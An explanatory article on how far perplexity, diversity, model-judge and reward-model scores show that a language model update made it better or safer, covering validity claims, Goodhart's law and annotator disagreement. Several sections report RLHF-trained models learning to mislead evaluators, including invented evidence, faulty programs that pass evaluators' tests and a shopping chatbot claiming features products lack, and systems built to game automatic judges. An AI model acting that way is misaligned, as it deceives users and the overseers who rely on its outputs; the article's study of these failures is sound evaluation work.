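# How far perplexity, diversity and reward scores show that a language model became better or safer

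## What a proxy metric is and what it must predict

A language model is a program that predicts text. Companies and researchers usually change a model after its first training. They train it further, rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation, or steer its internal activity while it runs. Any such change is an intervention. The developer then wants to know whether the model is better or safer than it was before.

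People could judge whether an update made a language model better or safer by reading outputs from both versions, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly compute automatic scores. A proxy metric is an automatic score used in place of a human judgement. That human judgement is the target judgement, which the developer should define in advance and the metric should predict. The before-and-after difference is the change in a score from the earlier version to the later one. For example, if a customer-support model's average quality score rises from 7.1 to 7.4 after an update, the difference is 0.3. Claiming that customers would prefer the new answers requires further evidence. "Better" and "safer" also need separate target judgements, because a model that refuses every request would get an excellent harm score without helping anyone.

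### How developers change a model, and what the scores measure

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that this list of probabilities is the model's actual output, and that some procedure then produces the visible text by picking a token from the list, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response.

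Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example responses, making the tokens in those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model is trained on their choices to score the quality of any response with a single number. Further training then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model's probabilities as the reference point. Best-of-n samples n responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the language model's parameters.

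KL divergence measures how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, one samples responses from the trained model, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses the original would rarely produce. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

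Automatic scores fall into a few kinds. A reward score is the number a reward model assigns to a response. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a scoring model, so predictable text gets a low value, with a minimum of 1. Diversity scores compare several outputs with one another, by counting repeated word sequences or measuring how similar the meanings are. Coherence and quality scores now come mostly from a model judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade other models' outputs. Harm scores come from classifiers or judges that look for toxic or dangerous content. Reward models and many harm classifiers learn from human verdicts, but perplexity and most diversity scores involve none, so any link between them and what people prefer has to be shown separately.

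### Correlation and agreement

To check a metric against human judgment, researchers collect two scores for each item, one from the metric and one from human raters. They can compare the two sets of scores in several ways, which can give very different answers.

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the metric's scores (x) to the human scores (y). It divides the sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all item pairs that the metric orders as people do. Kendall's τ subtracts the number of pairs ordered differently from the number ordered alike and, where there are no ties, divides by the total number of pairs. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic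 Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses the variant that allows for ties, (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)). P and Q are the numbers of pairs ranked alike and differently, and T and U are the numbers of pairs tied only in the metric or only in the human scores.

Agreement on labels such as pass and fail should be corrected for chance. The common measure is Cohen's κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A judge that gives every item the same label gets a κ of zero, however common that label is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that checks whether a bank's support agent verified the customer's input. With a hand-written prompt, the judge matched the human label 69% of the time, while always guessing the more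 common label would have matched it 78% of the time.

Suppose human raters score five models 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A "flipped" metric scores the same models 1, 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a "strict" metric scores them 0, 6, 7, 8 and 9. To compute κ, we count any score of 7 or more as a pass.

| Measure | Flipped metric | Strict metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.20 | 1.00 |
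| Pairwise accuracy | 40% | 100% |
| Cohen's κ at a pass mark of 7 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The flipped metric puts every pair of the four good models in the wrong order, but its Pearson correlation is still 0.80 because one terrible model sits far from the rest on both lists. Its κ is perfect because the pass mark falls between that model and the other four. The strict metric ranks all the models correctly but fails one that people would pass.

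Real judges show the same difference between correlation and agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 reached the top tier when compared by κ. Reporting both measures also helps to identify why judges' scores differ. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three model judges using Spearman correlation and Krippendorff's α, a relative of κ that works on absolute scores. The two values were nearly identical, even where both were low. If the judges had differed only in strictness, the Spearman correlation would have stayed high, so they must have disagreed about which outputs were better.

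### Four claims that go by the name of validity

The claim that a metric "agrees with humans" is unclear unless it specifies what was correlated with what. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, separates four claims. The outcome he considers is what users do after a product change goes live, such as whether a support ticket stays resolved, but the same distinctions apply when the outcome is a human verdict.

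| Claim | Unit of comparison | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level agreement | A single response | The judge's label beside a person's label |
| Cross-system agreement | A model | The metric's ranking of models beside a human ranking |
| Unit-level surrogacy | A user within one experiment | Score and outcome for the same user |
| Trial-level validity | An intervention | Paired differences from many past interventions |

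Most validation studies report output-level and cross-system agreement. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes the same two checks as standard for model judges of search results. They are probably common in large part because they take less work. One labelling session is enough to measure agreement on single outputs, and public leaderboards already supply human rankings of models. Evidence about interventions requires dozens of changes, with human measurements before and after each one.

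These two common checks can give different results for the same metric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model judges re-judge 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. On single battles every judge agreed poorly with the human vote, with κ between 0.05 and 0.30. On the ranking of the nine systems, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a κ of only 0.27 but almost completely reproduced the human ranking, with a τ of 0.89. Averaging over many battles removes much of the noise. Some of the low κ is also an artefact, since each battle has only one user's vote and the sample excluded human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The same pattern was found earlier in machine translation, where *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in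 natural language generation* (2019) records correlations above 0.9 for the word-overlap score BLEU on whole systems and below 0.5 on single segments.

So a metric can be poor on single outputs and good at ranking models. Good ranking on a leaderboard is not enough for a before-and-after comparison, because a leaderboard contains models of very different quality, whereas two versions of one model usually lie close together. Deutsch and colleagues measured the effect of such closeness on metrics for automatic summaries. BERTScore, which compares a summary with a human-written reference through learned word representations, had a τ of 0.77 with human rankings over all pairs of systems in one dataset. On the fifth of pairs with the closest scores, τ fell to 0.42. For ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, τ was 0.45 and 0.73 on two datasets. It dropped to 0.08 and 0.0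 among systems at most half a ROUGE point apart, and half a point was the average improvement that recent papers had claimed. Deutsch and colleagues concede that the exact figures are unreliable because few pairs are that close. Model judges have since replaced such metrics in much of this work, but Balog and colleagues found that these judges also had limited ability to detect small, statistically significant differences between search systems.

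There is a deeper problem than sensitivity. Schultzberg constructs two classes of intervention in which the change in the score and the change in the outcome are entirely unrelated. One class simply has higher averages on both. Pool the two and the squared correlation is 0.81, all of it from the gap between the classes. Anyone who used the pooled figure to judge a new change within either class would be relying on a relationship that does not exist there. He regards validation across different models as the extreme case, because it pools systems with huge gaps in capability and then applies the result to marginal changes. (The flipped metric above got its 0.80 in much the same way.)

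A judge that is right about most individual responses can still be wrong about whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. It may make different mistakes on the two versions' responses, for instance because it is less likely to recognise a good answer in the new style. The difference between the two versions' average scores then includes this bias as well as any real change, and the bias can be larger than the change.

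Unit-level surrogacy comes from clinical trials, where researchers ask whether a biomarker can replace survival as the measure of a treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice's version requires that, once we know a patient's biomarker, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Schultzberg proves with a small example that a metric can meet this condition and still fail to predict which interventions help. In the example, every intervention raises users' scores by one or two points on average. A higher score goes with a better outcome in half of the interventions and a worse one in the other half, scaled so that the average effect on the outcome is always +1 or −1. Prentice's condition holds perfectly within each intervention, because the change affects a user's outcome only through the score. Across interventions, however, users are equally likely to end up better or worse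 off, whatever the size of the score gain.

Conversely, a score can fail Prentice's condition and still predict an intervention's average effect. Suppose each intervention changes the average score and the average outcome by exactly the same amount, but an individual user's score is a noisy measurement. The change in the average score then predicts the change in the average outcome without error. Prentice's condition fails because knowing which version a user had still helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. In ordinary offline testing, unit-level surrogacy is hard even to define, since the score belongs to a test response and the outcome to a user who never saw it.

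The last of the four claims is trial-level validity, the degree to which differences in a proxy metric predict differences in the target judgement across many interventions. It is the only one with the same form as the developer's question. If a developer knows that human readers nearly always preferred the output of past fine-tuning runs that raised the quality score by 0.3, they have reason to expect the same of the next such run. A κ or a leaderboard correlation doesn't support that expectation.

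Gupta and colleagues at the digital bank Nubank provide one of the few examples of such evidence. For successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, they compared the change in the failure rate reported by model judges with the change in customer satisfaction. Two versions with failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower gained the most satisfaction, 37 points, and one that hardly improved on the judges' score gained almost nothing. This is encouraging, but the versions built on one another, so they are not independent trials. The team had also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising variants before launch, so the data exclude any variant that customers would have liked but the judges did not.

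Schultzberg's own test used 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that ran randomised experiments on its headlines. He had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for measurement noise, changes in the rating accounted for only about 2% of the variation in changes in click-through. The ratings were precise, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. A vague headline may well attract clicks, so the model could rate clarity accurately and its ratings could still be useless for predicting click-through.

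Trial-level validity always depends on the kind of intervention. Past prompt revisions can help forecast the effect of the next one, but they are much less informative about switching to a different base model. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about experiments that replace human participants with language models: historical data can test some of the necessary assumptions, but researchers generally can't verify the effect of a new intervention without human outcomes.

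### Reading a metric and optimising it

Interventions differ in whether the metric helped produce the change or only measured it. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new examples and then computes a reward score for both versions is only measuring. A developer who runs RLHF against the same reward model is optimising the score, because it determines what the later version is like. Best-of-n also optimises the score, by selection. So does picking the best of twenty prompts by their scores, though people who do this seldom think of it as optimisation. Perplexity can be used either way. As Serrano and colleagues point out, language-model training works by lowering the logarithm of perplexity on the training text, whereas perplexity on fresh text is normally only measured.

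The distinction matters because of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The mildest form requires only random error. Suppose a reward score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average is then, in expectation, only one point better than average, and the other point is error. Picking the top scorer of many responses therefore selects for favourable error as well as for quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and treats it as the easiest form to handle, since one can discount the score accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is worse, because hard optimisation pushes outputs into regions where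 nobody has checked the relation between score and quality, and that relation may change abruptly there.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal. If enormous errors are not rare enough, the highest scores may come mostly from errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same set-up and models optimisation as keeping only the cases that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. It asks whether score and goal remain correlated among the cases that are left. Validation studies normally report the correlation over all cases, which doesn't show whether it holds among the highest-scoring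 ones.

A metric can agree with human judgments overall and still misjudge a system built to score well on it, as a case from search evaluation shows. For a 2024 competition between systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, an automatic judge produced rankings that correlated with those from human assessors. Balog and colleagues report that Clarke and Dietz examined a submission built specifically for that kind of judge, which ranked 5th under automatic evaluation and 28th under manual assessment. So when a model has been trained against a metric, the metric's relevant track record is how well it matched human judgments of earlier models trained against it about as hard.

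## Choosing the human judgement to check metrics against

A metric's agreement with human judgement depends on which people judge, what they see and how long they have. Two sensible choices of judgement can disagree about the same update. For example, customers might prefer a support model's new answers while a billing specialist finds more wrong refund amounts in them. Someone who already knows that the reward score went up will be tempted to choose the judgement that also favours the update. Before computing any score, the developer should therefore specify the judges, the exact question they answer, the material they see, the time limit and how ties are treated.

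| Judgement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd preference votes | Cheap, quick and close to what ordinary users like | Voters seldom check facts |
| Trained annotators with a rubric | Separate counts for each kind of error | The rubric influences the verdict |
| Domain experts | They catch errors that laypeople miss | Cost keeps the number of labels small |
| Checks of correctness | Style has little influence on them | Many requests have no checkable answer |
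| User outcomes | Closest to what the product is for | Slow, noisy and mostly available only after release |

Crowds are the right people to judge how a text strikes readers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure similarity as people perceive it, so in *Estimating LLM Consistency* they asked 2,976 people to rate how close in meaning two answers to the same prompt were. Four automatic similarity scores had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with these ratings overall. For two of the three models tested, however, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.91 on questions about short stories and only 0.58 to 0.70 on prompts from real chats. The human ratings used to check a metric therefore have to come from the kind of prompt that the claim is about.

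Crowd votes are much weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it far less. A rubric makes such errors visible, but it also changes how people rate the whole response. When raters went through the error list first, their overall scores followed the listed errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Judgements on one rubric item can also affect judgements on another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the facts were no worse.

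A user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation can differ from how well things turn out for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated shoppers who ask a chatbot about products and then buy one or leave. A shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. RLHF on ratings given straight after the conversation kept raising satisfaction while utility fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. When raters saw the simulated result of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and utility rose together. Language models played both shoppers and raters in these training runs, so the runs show how satisfaction and utility can diverge but don't measure how often real customers are worse off.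 In the paper's online study with people, the models trained on ratings given after seeing the result did better on both measures.

### How disagreement between annotators limits a metric

No metric can agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined human preferences between three pairs of chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and found that on average 74% to 81% of raters sided with the majority. People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Judge's Verdict*, where annotators graded the accuracy of answers, agreement between two people averaged κ = 0.80, and model judges had to come close to that to count as human-like.

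Suppose two annotators prefer the same answer on 70% of pairs, and a metric agrees with one of them on 68%. Whether the metric is almost as good as a person depends on why the annotators disagree.

If 40% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the other 60% are a coin toss, the annotators will agree on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of pairs. No metric can predict a coin toss, so 70% is also the most that any metric can reach. A metric that reaches 68% is therefore excellent, because it must be right on 95% of the obvious pairs (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.68).

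Or perhaps every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and setting this to 0.70 gives a = 0.82. A perfect metric would agree with a single annotator on 82% of pairs. A metric that agrees on 68% picks the better answer in only 78% of pairs.

These are the two extremes. Call d the margin on a pair, meaning the gap between the shares of annotators who prefer each answer. Two annotators agree at a rate of (1 + mean of d²)/2, and the best possible metric agrees with one annotator at a rate of (1 + mean of d)/2. Agreement of 70% fixes the mean of d² at 0.4, so the mean of d lies between 0.4 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 70% and 82%. (The two-point gap between 68% and 70% may also be noise. On 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is nearly five points.)

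To find out which case applies, the developer needs several labels per pair on at least part of the sample, and should look separately at the pairs on which people are unanimous, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items with five human labels each. Over all items in one dataset, Krippendorff's α between the model's usual answer and the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 between people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time. The items that divided people had hidden this in the overall figure, since even a random label always matches one of two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question.

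A metric can also agree with people for a bad reason. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, built a crude score for computer programs by running only the two easiest tests for each problem. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, while the programs' correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. Ranking the two measures by agreement with people would therefore have put the crude score above correctness. Adding evaluators wouldn't necessarily help, because annotators can all agree and still be wrong, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out.

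### Human judgement is a proxy too

Hosking and colleagues tested one source of shared error directly. They gave five chatbots of 2023 hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. The three researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The two groups reported these rates of factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
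|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

A developer who changed the model's tone from cautious to assertive and relied on the crowd's judgements would have reported that factual errors fell by two thirds. The researchers' own labels suggest that errors increased. The researchers admit that these labels are not strictly unbiased, and 300 examples spread over five instructions leaves only about 60 for each tone, so the increase could be due to chance. The crowd's undercount of errors in assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

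Wen and colleagues asked whether training can produce the same effect without anyone requesting it. They ran RLHF on two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The question-answering model went through training twice, with a different reward model each time. Evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage at hand, or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two question-answering runs and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness hardly changed. Among the questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted far more of the trained model's outputs:

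| Run | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

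This result has not held up well as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that training cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so the language model could still learn to sound persuasive but had little chance to learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three runs with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their training curves). Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. However, they don't mention the truncation in their paper, and they present the set-up as standard practice.

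Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human evaluation or the other two runs, and they accept the general risk that training on human approval rewards misleading people. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a well-known case from a deployed product. The flaw in the training also matters less for choosing a target judgement, because whatever made the trained model persuasive, paid evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted many more of its wrong answers. Approval under a time limit is therefore a poor target judgement for a claim about correctness.

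### Getting better labels

The weaknesses of human votes don't make automatic scores better evidence. A reward model tends to pick up the biases of the voters it learned from, and perplexity and diversity scores don't check facts. A score that averages over thousands of votes may well be more reliable than one hurried voter, because random errors cancel out. But showing this requires labels that are more accurate than the votes, and those have to come from more careful human work. Unit tests and answer keys are automatic but still deserve trust, because people did that careful work when they wrote them.

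Evaluators probably need both more time and access to sources. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, three to five readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers. Training a model directly on such correctness labels raised its accuracy, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

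Labelling every response carefully is usually too expensive, but experts can review a random subsample. They should see outputs from both versions of the model without knowing which version produced each one. The developer should calculate the crowd workers' error rate separately for each version, because unequal rates would bias the before-and-after difference. The developer can later use the same expert labels to correct the automatic scores.

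### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people see the old and the new version's answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer wants to tell a 55% win rate for the new version from the 50% expected if there is no difference. The usual requirements are a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.842. The number of comparisons is

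n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783.

Detecting a 60% win rate takes only 194 comparisons, while detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the sample needed. A 55% win rate takes 783 comparisons, or about 980 if a fifth of them end in ties and the developer drops those. These figures assume independent votes, so the 783 comparisons must use different prompts. Ten votes on each of 78 prompts would give the developer much less information.

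The 55% here is a share of individual votes. If the developer means that the new answer is really better on 55% of prompts, annotator error makes the difference harder to detect. With annotators who find the better answer 82% of the time, as in the second case above, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53.2% in the votes, and detecting it takes about 1,960 comparisons. Taking the majority of three votes reduces the number of prompts to about 1,160 but raises the number of votes to nearly 3,500. Single votes on many prompts therefore require fewer votes in total. A few hundred prompts should still get three or more votes each, because the developer can't otherwise calculate how often the annotators agree.

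## How well reward models predict human preference

Reward models learn from human comparisons, so one would expect them to predict human votes better than other automatic scores do. Most research tests which reward models work well for training language models, so it gives only indirect evidence of whether a higher score means a better model.

### How training determines what the score means

To train a reward model on people's choices, developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its output with a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The number gets its meaning from a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard version, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

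P = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

The predicted probability that a response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, or log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). It is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by 2. Training lowers the average loss, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

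The scores have no absolute zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between them and the loss unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because the two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt. A score of 4 on a cooking question and 2 on a legal question therefore doesn't show that the cooking answer is better. When both versions of a model answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant cancels out of the before-and-after difference. If a developer compares the average reward on last month's and this month's traffic, the constants don't cancel, because the prompts differ.

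Scores from different reward models aren't comparable either. In theory, a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, but in practice the size of the gaps depends on how noisy the labels were and how long training lasted. A gain of 0.5 under one reward model may therefore reflect a smaller improvement than a gain of 0.3 under another. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts all its reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A developer can do something similar by dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the old version's scores.

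The average gain can also mislead when a single reward model scores both versions. Suppose the new version's answers score 6 points higher on 10% of prompts and a third of a point lower on the other 90%. The average rises by 0.3, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the new answer only 0.1 × 0.998 + 0.9 × 0.417 ≈ 48% of the time. The share of prompts on which the new answer scores higher is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

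### Agreement with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, using votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Their benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Accuracy is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the reward model scores the user's choice higher. The first two columns of figures below cover only prompts classed as hard and come from the benchmark's page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues). The third shows how often each scorer rated a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same language model, on tests with checkable answers. The last shows the human rating of a language model that Frick and colleagues trained with that reward model, in an experiment discussed later.

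| Scorer | Accuracy on single votes | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 models | Prefers the correct answer | Arena score after training (untouched model: 1178) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 | – | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Length rule | 59.8% | 0.34 | 46% | – |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
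| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |

The length rule is a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, picks the longer answer. It agreed with the votes about as often as a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and the half-point difference between them is within sampling error. Voters may favor longer answers to hard questions because those answers are more complete, or because length itself impresses them, and the votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. On the questions with checkable answers, the length rule did worse than chance, and on programming tasks it picked the correct program only 31% of the time.

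A reward model trained on human votes can learn to reward length. If an update made answers longer, the developer should also compare the two versions on only the prompts where their answers are about equally long. If the gain disappears on those prompts, it probably came from length, though the extra text may still have been useful. Length-controlled win rates make a similar adjustment when a model is the judge.

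The GPT-4o judge disagreed with the voter on nearly a third of pairs but still ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge matches the voter 68% of the time, whichever model the voter chose. The judge then prefers A on 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 53.6% of prompts. Its errors shrink A's margin above 50% from 10 points to 3.6, but A is still ahead. With roughly 500 comparisons per model on the hard prompts, the average is steady enough to rank most of the models correctly.

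Averaging works only if the errors don't favour particular models. The length rule's errors all favour models that write long answers, so averaging can't remove them. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.34, while Nemotron reached 0.86 with the same accuracy on single votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma had the lowest accuracy in the table but a correlation of 0.95, presumably because its errors were spread evenly across the models.

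Disagreement between voters limits the accuracy any scorer can reach, and newer models have hardly improved on 67%. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models as judges on PPE's human votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 69.8%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, only 62.7%. Single Arena votes are probably too noisy, or too dependent on style, to distinguish between strong judges, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising a good answer.

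Reward models also predict what people in general like, which may not be what a particular user wants. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one that met the asker's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The tested models saw the question but not the user's history, and the best of them picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time in any topic area. That figure may overstate how well the models predict personal preferences. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.3 to 4.6, so a model could sometimes be right just by picking the answer that was better for anyone.

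### Whether accurate reward models produce better language models

Frick and colleagues tested with real users whether a more accurate reward model also produces a better language model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred response in a training pair, and another response became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. They collected 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified ones.

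Five of the nine trained models beat the untouched model's score of 1178, and the best reached 1216. On the usual Arena scale, a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of votes. The fifth-best model's margin of error overlaps with the untouched model's. The other four models scored between 1172 and 1176, which is not a detectable change. Each reward model had selected the responses it scored highest, but in four of the nine cases the training produced no measurable benefit for users.

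A reward model's accuracy on human votes best predicted which models improved, with a correlation of up to 0.77. How well it ranked the 20 other language models had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma ranked them almost perfectly, but this didn't help because DPO needs a reward model to distinguish between 16 responses from one model. A reward model whose errors are spread evenly across 20 models can rank those models correctly and still misjudge which of one model's responses is better. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts was often more informative than its average, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category.

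However, with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the standard approximation. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category. OffsetBias was less accurate than the length rule on the hard prompts but produced the fourth-best model.

#### Selecting responses and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues had far more data for best-of-n. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose from 16 candidate answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.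 Most of the seven tests check correctness, so the result is stronger evidence about finding right answers than about pleasing users.

The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average to about 60. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide differences that appeared later in training.

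Training with some of the highest-scoring reward models gave results well below this plateau. Performance fell most when the reward model was built on a different model from the one being trained. The trained model was Tülu 3, and the reward models that failed were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

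This seems to conflict with the experiment by Frick and colleagues, where a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised Llama's score to 1204. The results probably differ because DPO and best-of-n use the reward model only to choose among responses that the starting model already produces. In PPO, the language model keeps changing in response to the scores, and it may move towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark still predicted best-of-n results where it failed to predict PPO results, which fits this explanation.

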